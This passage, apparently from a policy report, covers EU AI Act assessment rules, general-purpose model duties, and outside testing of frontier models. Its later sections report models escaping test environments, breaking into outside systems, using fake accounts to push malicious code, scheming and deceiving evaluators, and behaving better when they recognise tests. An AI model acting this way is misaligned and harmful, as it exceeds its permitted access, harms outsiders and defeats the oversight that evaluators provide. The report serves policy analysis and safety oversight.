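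The Commission will make these changes by delegated act. Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to object, so an act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028. That would be after the deadline for notified bodies to apply for designation and six months before manufacturers must comply. If the Commission misses its deadline, the full requirements apply.

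Guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures are due on 1 August 2027. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies for standards or other documents that help companies comply with both laws together. These documents will build on the AI standards, so they are unlikely to be ready before the AI standards are finished.

### Machinery

The amendment treats machinery differently, by moving the 2023 machinery regulation from Section A to Section B. A factory robot that uses a self-learning camera system to stop when a worker comes near will therefore be assessed under the machinery regulation alone, which already requires a notified body for such systems. Machinery assessors do not need a designation under the AI Act, so the Act's codes for product laws start at number two and do not include machinery.

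To avoid a gap, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for such systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act to benefit from a presumption of conformity.

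Complying with one law is simpler for the manufacturer than complying with two. If the Commission finishes on time, workers should get much the same protection from a robot that fails to detect them. It is less clear how well requirements on "health and safety" will cover other rights, for example when a robot's cameras also record how fast each person works.

### The revision of the medical device rules

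Device manufacturers wanted the same treatment. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the medical device rules and moving them to Section B as well. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would then have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts more detailed rules under device law.

Parliament tried to make the move sooner, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and voted for this by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, welcomed the vote and stressed that safeguards such as human oversight and data governance would remain, within the existing device assessment. The Council wanted both laws to apply, and it prevailed in the agreement of 7 May.

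The Commission's separate proposal continued, however, and in June the Council of the European Union reported that several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Others wanted more specific powers to write AI rules into device law. Health ministers agreed their position on the proposal on 8 December 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament planned to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate a final text.

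If devices move to Section B, Article 43(3) will no longer apply to the X-ray software. The software's assessors will lose their right under the AI Act to examine training data unless device law gives them a similar one. The machinery regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements by a fixed date. A duty to take those requirements into account whenever the Commission adopts new rules is weaker, because it has no effect if the Commission adopts none.

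The proposal also rewrites the classification of medical software so that more of it falls into class I, although Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* finds it unclear how much would move. Class I software generally needs no assessment by a notified body, and without that requirement it would not be high-risk as a product under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A change to device law could therefore remove both the outside assessment and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

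TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement on the ministers' position, warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would create safety gaps. The association represents German testing companies, which earn money from such checks. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, was PIP's notified body. The association suggests reducing checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would save effort where problems are least likely, but PIP also had a clean record with its auditors for more than a decade.

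Notified bodies for medical devices broadly support the revision's aims. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), Team-NB credits the 2017 rules with improving quality and clinical evidence, but it too is concerned about reduced scrutiny. Several member states fear that a planned cut in fees for small manufacturers could threaten the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. Losing any of them would worsen the shortage just as they start assessing AI.

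## General-purpose models, with duties from 2025 and enforcement from 2026

Developers can release general-purpose models in the EU without a certificate, a CE mark or an assessment by a notified body. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Four months later it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

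### Why these models need no certificate

A notified body judges a high-risk system in light of its intended purpose. It can test the football company's software because it knows what the software is for and can count the false alerts. A model like the one behind ChatGPT can draft contracts, write software and discuss a user's illness, so nobody could list all its uses, let alone set an acceptable error rate for each.

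That is probably the main reason the AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems but not for the models behind them. Model providers instead have to keep records and share information, and the Commission can demand evidence from them at any time.

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's announcement, describes them in similar terms:

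- It must keep technical documentation for the authorities.
- It must give companies that build systems on the model the information they need.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty and the first two, unless they pose a systemic risk.

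The second duty also affects conformity assessment, because a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model needs this information for its own technical documentation. If the model's developer refuses to supply it, the company can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for doing so.

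### The compute threshold

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers).

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

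Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

The developer can check this against its hardware. If it ran 4,000 chips for 65 days, each averaging 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would also be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. But the Act counts all the computation that goes into a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these steps took another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the stricter duties would apply.

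The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training ends. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

The threshold is a crude measure of danger. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model had a trillion parameters but used 32 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold, and the model could still be very capable. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can also change the threshold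 by delegated act.

### What Article 55 requires

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

1. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date, standardised methods. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which it must document.
2. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
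4. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

Article 55 does not require outsiders to do any of this testing, so a company could comply with the wording of the law using only its own staff. Parliament's 2023 negotiating position mentioned evaluation with independent experts, but the final article does not. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and the annex on technical documentation also allows either kind.

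### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

Providers that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accept a stricter rule. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk.

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will manage these risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. ALLAI (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological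 and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 3.5 adds the outsiders. As quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. The Code sets these terms:

- **Qualifications:** The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience in evaluating models. Experts in hacking would not qualify to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators must also have information security procedures and agree to protect trade secrets.
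- **Access:** According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), adequate access can include the model's internal signals, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because the public one may simply refuse a dangerous request, which reveals little about what it could do if someone removed the safeguards.
- **Information:** Evaluators receive technical details, earlier test results and information on training data, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
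- **Time:** The Code gives at least 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations.
- **Resources:** Evaluators need enough computing power, staff and engineering support, for example to find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one on the risk in question. Benchmark results form part of the comparison, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article. The signatory must also foresee no materially different ways in which the new model could cause harm, and know of no differences in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. For example, if a new version of a chatbot is better at hacking but no better at biology, its developer might skip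 outside tests for biological weapons but would still need them for cyberattacks.

The second exception applies if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then release the model without outside tests, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A call of that length followed by 20 business days of testing would have to start about eight weeks before release.

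The signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model, which must include any available reports from the outside evaluators or explain which exception applied. After release, the signatory must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the first exception applies. It promises not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

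These evaluators have much less power than a notified body. The developer chooses them and decides for itself whether to release the model. The Commission can also appoint experts of its own under Article 92:

| Assessor | Who chooses it | When it works | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Usually the provider | Before sale, with later audits | It refuses the certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system |
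| External evaluator under the Code | The provider | Before release, and sometimes afterwards | The provider must consider the result, but can still judge the risk acceptable |
| Expert appointed under Article 92 | The Commission | When the Commission orders an evaluation | The Commission can demand safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model |

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In July 2025, xAI called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and described the copyright rules as an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond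 the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also not on the list.

Providers that stay outside the Code have the same legal duties, but the European Commission expects them to show compliance by other means. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that these providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta could therefore try to show that internal tests alone are enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

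Signing the Code brings less legal protection than many people assumed. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as giving a "presumption of conformity", the benefit that comes with following harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council rejected that reading in a recital to the 2026 amendment, describing the legal effect of such codes as "limited". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have made the code generally valid across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

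The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under it into account when it sets a fine. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company could hire every evaluator that Appendix 3.5 requires and still face a fine, for instance if it ignored their findings.

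### The Commission's powers

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

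The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August 2026. They let the Commission demand the same access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to its weights (parameters). The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the provider could see from the logs which weaknesses the inspectors were looking for and prepare its answers. A notified body has much more limited access to a trained model.

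The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list or choose members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI providers from at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work, since developers are the main customers for model evaluations. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

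The AI Office also buys technical help. The European Commission reports that one call for tenders on AI safety included a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. If there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can keep a model off the market. This is the closest EU law comes to blocking a release, but the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time.

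Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million. A provider can also be fined for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

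### What the Commission has done since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on providers' cooperation. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which providers supplied information and the Office pressed them to improve their handling of systemic risks. As enforcement approached, the Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and began adding 38 people to the Office, as Fortune (2026) reported.

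The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had contacted more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

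Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, explains that the Commission's requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. The Commission asked a smaller group of leading developers, which it did not name, how they protect their models from theft, what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations. So outside testing has been part of enforcement from the beginning, even though Article 55 does not require it.

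Two incidents that summer led to further requests. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made the requests public at a summit in Dublin in October.

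On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's more cautious response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law extends that far.

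The companies' position would be weaker if the models were already on sale, because the exemption covers only activity before release. Both companies also signed the Code, which commits them to assessing risks throughout development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so the Commission would still need to show a breach of the Act.

### Too weak or too demanding

Critics can argue that the rules are too weak because the Act doesn't require external testing, and companies that commit to it under the Code choose their own evaluators. The Code also doesn't specify how much access is "adequate", so a developer can offer limited access and call it sufficient. ALLAI has criticised the Code on fundamental rights. The four risks that every signatory must assess do not include discrimination, for example, so the provider largely decides whether such a risk is systemic.

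The AI Office may also have too few staff to make full use of its wide powers of access. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The largest developers employ far more specialists than the Office does.

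Companies that find the rules too demanding object mainly to the Code. Besides the complaints from Meta and xAI, they can point to a shortage of evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, found that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Eight weeks to find and use an evaluator is also long for a company that updates its models every month or two. Each outsider with deep access to a model also adds to the risk that it is leaked or stolen.

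The shortage of evaluators is real, but it is a weak argument against the rule because the Code already excuses a company that cannot find one. That exception may be too generous, since a developer in a hurry benefits if its search fails, and it writes the call for applicants itself. The objection about speed is stronger, although the exception for similarly safe models should cover many small updates.

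The Commission could make the second exception harder to misuse by publishing the standing list of experts that its procedural rules allow. A developer would then struggle to claim that no qualified evaluator existed. But an expert who had worked for a developer would look less independent if the Commission later wanted to hire them to check that developer's model.

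## Outside testing of frontier models in practice, 2023 to 2026

Developers let outsiders test their most advanced systems, known as frontier models, more than two years before the EU asked them to in its Code of Practice. At first the testers could do little more than send questions to an unreleased model for a few weeks. By November 2026 some had agreements to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access to training records and staff. Outside testers have found faults and exposed some overconfident claims, but the developers still decide who gets access.

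### The first tests, 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a small nonprofit now called METR test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. GPT-4 could not, according to its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. But the testers could not train the model further for the task, and they did not have access to the final version.

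Governments joined in at a summit in November 2023, where Britain launched an institute to test frontier models and the United States announced one of its own. Apollo Research (2024), a British evaluator, had prepared a demonstration for the summit showing that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. The following year, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

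Developers have sometimes changed a product after outside testing. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and reported that it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own researchers had seen similar behaviour, so it is unclear how much Apollo's findings contributed to the fix. The same year the American institute, now called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.

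In both cases the testers found a specific fault that the developer could reproduce and repair. It is much harder for testers to establish that a model is safe.

### What testers can see

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough, because a model may give no dangerous answers only because testers did not ask the right question. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal signals, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Evaluators now also ask for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on an answer.

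| Access | What the tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model can do a task, or misbehaves in a given situation | Whether a better method would have drawn out more |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a failure was a mistake or a choice, and whether the model mentioned being in a test | Whether the written reasoning matches what drives the answer |
| Weights and internal signals | What the model can do after further training, and how it behaves when the tester alters its internal signals | How the company uses and monitors the model |
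| Internal documents, logs and staff | Whether the developer's claims match its records | Whether the developer has shown everything relevant |

Outsiders can test a model without permission if its developer publishes the weights. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. When the weights are not public, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run experiments through a controlled interface that doesn't allow them to download the model, to limit the risk of leaks.

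A newer idea is to run tests in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. The nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, but on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For now, developers mostly protect their secrets by bringing testers onto their premises.

### Three checks of Anthropic's Mythos models

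METR examined three of Anthropic's Mythos models before deployment in 2026. It focused on whether they could automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than anyone can make it safe.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks left.

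METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, relying mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days, and could read the model's reasoning.

METR (2026) published the third summary in November, giving its view of Mythos 5.2 as of 23 September. It considered the model substantially more capable than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain about this.

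METR did the last two evaluations without pay. It drafted the summaries, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. Anthropic deployed all three models, and METR had no power to block the deployments.

METR relied more on information from Anthropic as its own tests became too easy for the models. By contrast, a laboratory can measure a kettle's leakage current without relying on the manufacturer to say how dangerous the kettle is. METR can write harder tasks, but each takes time to build, and a new model may solve it within months.

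### Tests that harmed outsiders

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected it to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer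 gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

This test produced better evidence about the model's conduct than a questionnaire could have, but it also burdened people who had never agreed to take part. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests built by a single evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

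Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it first searched its records. It discovered the missing records in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A frontier model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody intended this.

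This undermines the usual statistics. If a tester sees no bad behaviour in 1,000 independent runs, a standard rule gives an upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

The rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. If it does not, another 100,000 runs will not help.

The problem has already prevented an assessment. In January 2026 Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal opinion on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's main disagreement was that the model's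 awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking test, but AISI and Anthropic have a similar disagreement about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

Testers with access to a model's internals can investigate whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Testers can also study records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which looks less like a test. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't use either method.

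### METR's review of October 2026

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages and dates from August, the company assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One part deals with misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low, and built its case on eight claims:

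1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4.
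6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Three METR researchers checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They asked whether the risk was low as of July 2026 and whether Anthropic's evidence showed it. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The researchers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

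Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is probably their most serious criticism, because if the methods could miss a higher risk, failing to find one is weak evidence that the risk is low.

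Confidential examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the researchers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to tell. The researchers could not search Anthropic's systems to check whether the examples were typical.

A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also weakens with each new model, and METR's experience with Mythos 5 in June shows that even capabilities are becoming hard to measure. Once models can do serious harm covertly, Anthropic will have to rely on the claims about alignment and safeguards that METR found less convincing.

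METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated research part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what its model could do. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

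METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion in its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A sceptic may wonder whether METR would ever publish the opposite conclusion about a company that gives it access. The reviews are still useful beyond their conclusions, because they identify which parts of the company's argument are weak.

### Evaluators inside the companies

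Most of these reviews came after the fact, and most tests looked at a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that a model may do harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that much depends on the company's own controls.

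METR had tried a broader approach between February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information on how it used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but not one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down.

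The companies could not veto the report, but each could have left the project without the public knowing at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR said it left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over their publications and may demand redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

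METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see the main conclusions and descriptions of what was removed, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

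The confidential files also showed that Anthropic was less certain than its public wording suggested, though that wording was not false. In August, the company publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

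OpenAI announced four pilots of its own on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
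- **Transluce**, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. It describes the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internals of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

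Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer could therefore tell Apollo about a serious fault that Apollo is unable to report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

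Apollo has already used them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it was public knowledge on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against their users.

### Proposals for professional auditing

Some researchers want to replace these individually negotiated agreements with an auditing profession. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

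That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outsiders with deep and secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety.

They define four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and access, much as in many current tests. The highest should give enough confidence to support a treaty between states that do not trust each other. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Labelling evaluations by level would help readers, who now have to check the details to learn whether an "independent evaluation" involved ten days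 of prompting or four months of on-site work.

Audits also need standards to check against, and Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The AI Act's assessments face the same danger. Rules for evaluators themselves are only beginning to appear. METR, Transluce and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025, and its first standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, and OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Notified bodies must meet comparable conditions by law, and a public authority can withdraw their appointment, but no authority supervises evaluators of frontier models in this way.

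One objection to outside assessments is that they take a lot of expert work. Apollo's pilot alone will take two person-years to examine one company on a narrow set of questions. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the large developers, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but insists that they complement internal processes rather than replace them. That seems right but incomplete. Six outside assessors cannot repeat the work of a whole safety department, but they can check samples of it, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

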